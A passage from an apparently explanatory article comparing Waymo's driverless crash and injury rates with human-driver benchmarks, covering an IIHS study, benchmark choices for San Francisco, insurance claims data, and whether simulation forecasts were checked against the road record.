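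Waymo's record is weaker evidence about deaths alone, which the company groups with serious injuries. Its cars have driven almost 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated a fatality test would need, but human drivers at the national average would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, reaches a similar overall result with an earlier and smaller sample. The researchers work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving their automated cars, while human drivers often do not report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether each would have led a reasonable person to call the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved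 driverless Waymo cars.

From 2021 to 2024, those Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles, compared with 222 billion by people in the same areas. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Whether anyone was injured is unknown for seven Waymo crashes. Counting all crashes of unknown severity, human and automated, as injury crashes would raise this ratio to about 0.25.

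Some of the difference has little to do with how the cars drive. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. There were only three crashes with cyclists, and the ratio was 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69), which is compatible with a large improvement or a large deterioration.

The two analyses agree less well city by city, mainly because they use different comparison groups. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo gives 6.71. Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.5 to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that it assumes people do not report. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area.

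This choice affects the overall reduction, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts. With the IIHS rate for that city, corrected for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 71 per cent instead of 82. That rate is probably too low for a fleet that works mostly in the city centre, but even with it, the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would.

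The human benchmark also includes old cars and drunk drivers, but insurance claims allow a stricter comparison. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models with modern assistance systems. Newer cars evidently explain little of the difference.

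None of this transfers to other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash across all companies that report to the American regulator. This comparison doesn't need mileage data, but without it the paper cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do.

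An average can also hide a specific weakness. Some of Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses during the period this record covers. The total also mixes many software versions, and about a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. But the results have been stable so far. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions over the first 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. After 271.3 million miles, the reduction was still 96 per cent.

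### Comparing a forecast with the record

A developer could test whether its simulation works by publishing a predicted crash rate before release and comparing it with the actual rate afterwards. Waymo calls its road record "retrospective validation" of its performance, but it publishes a comparison with human drivers rather than with an earlier forecast. Werling and colleagues don't compare predicted and actual crash rates for BMW's system either.

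The closest thing to such a test is to compare the pattern of crashes in simulation with the pattern on the road. In Waymo's 2021 simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, its system could avoid or make less severe every crash except those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. On the road, rear-end injury crashes have fallen by 48 per cent, much less than injury crashes at junctions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often, and the second difference could be due to chance.

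The simulation therefore identified the right weakness. This weakness was easy to predict, because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. The simulation also gave no rate that could be checked against the record.

A numerical forecast would be a much harder test, and the data to check it already exist for common outcomes. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate its rate to within about 15 per cent, so a forecast that was off by a third would be clearly wrong. With only 3 serious crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the observed rate to almost three times it. Separate forecasts for each crash type would reveal more than a single total, since a simulator that predicts too few crashes at junctions and too many on straight roads can still get the total right.
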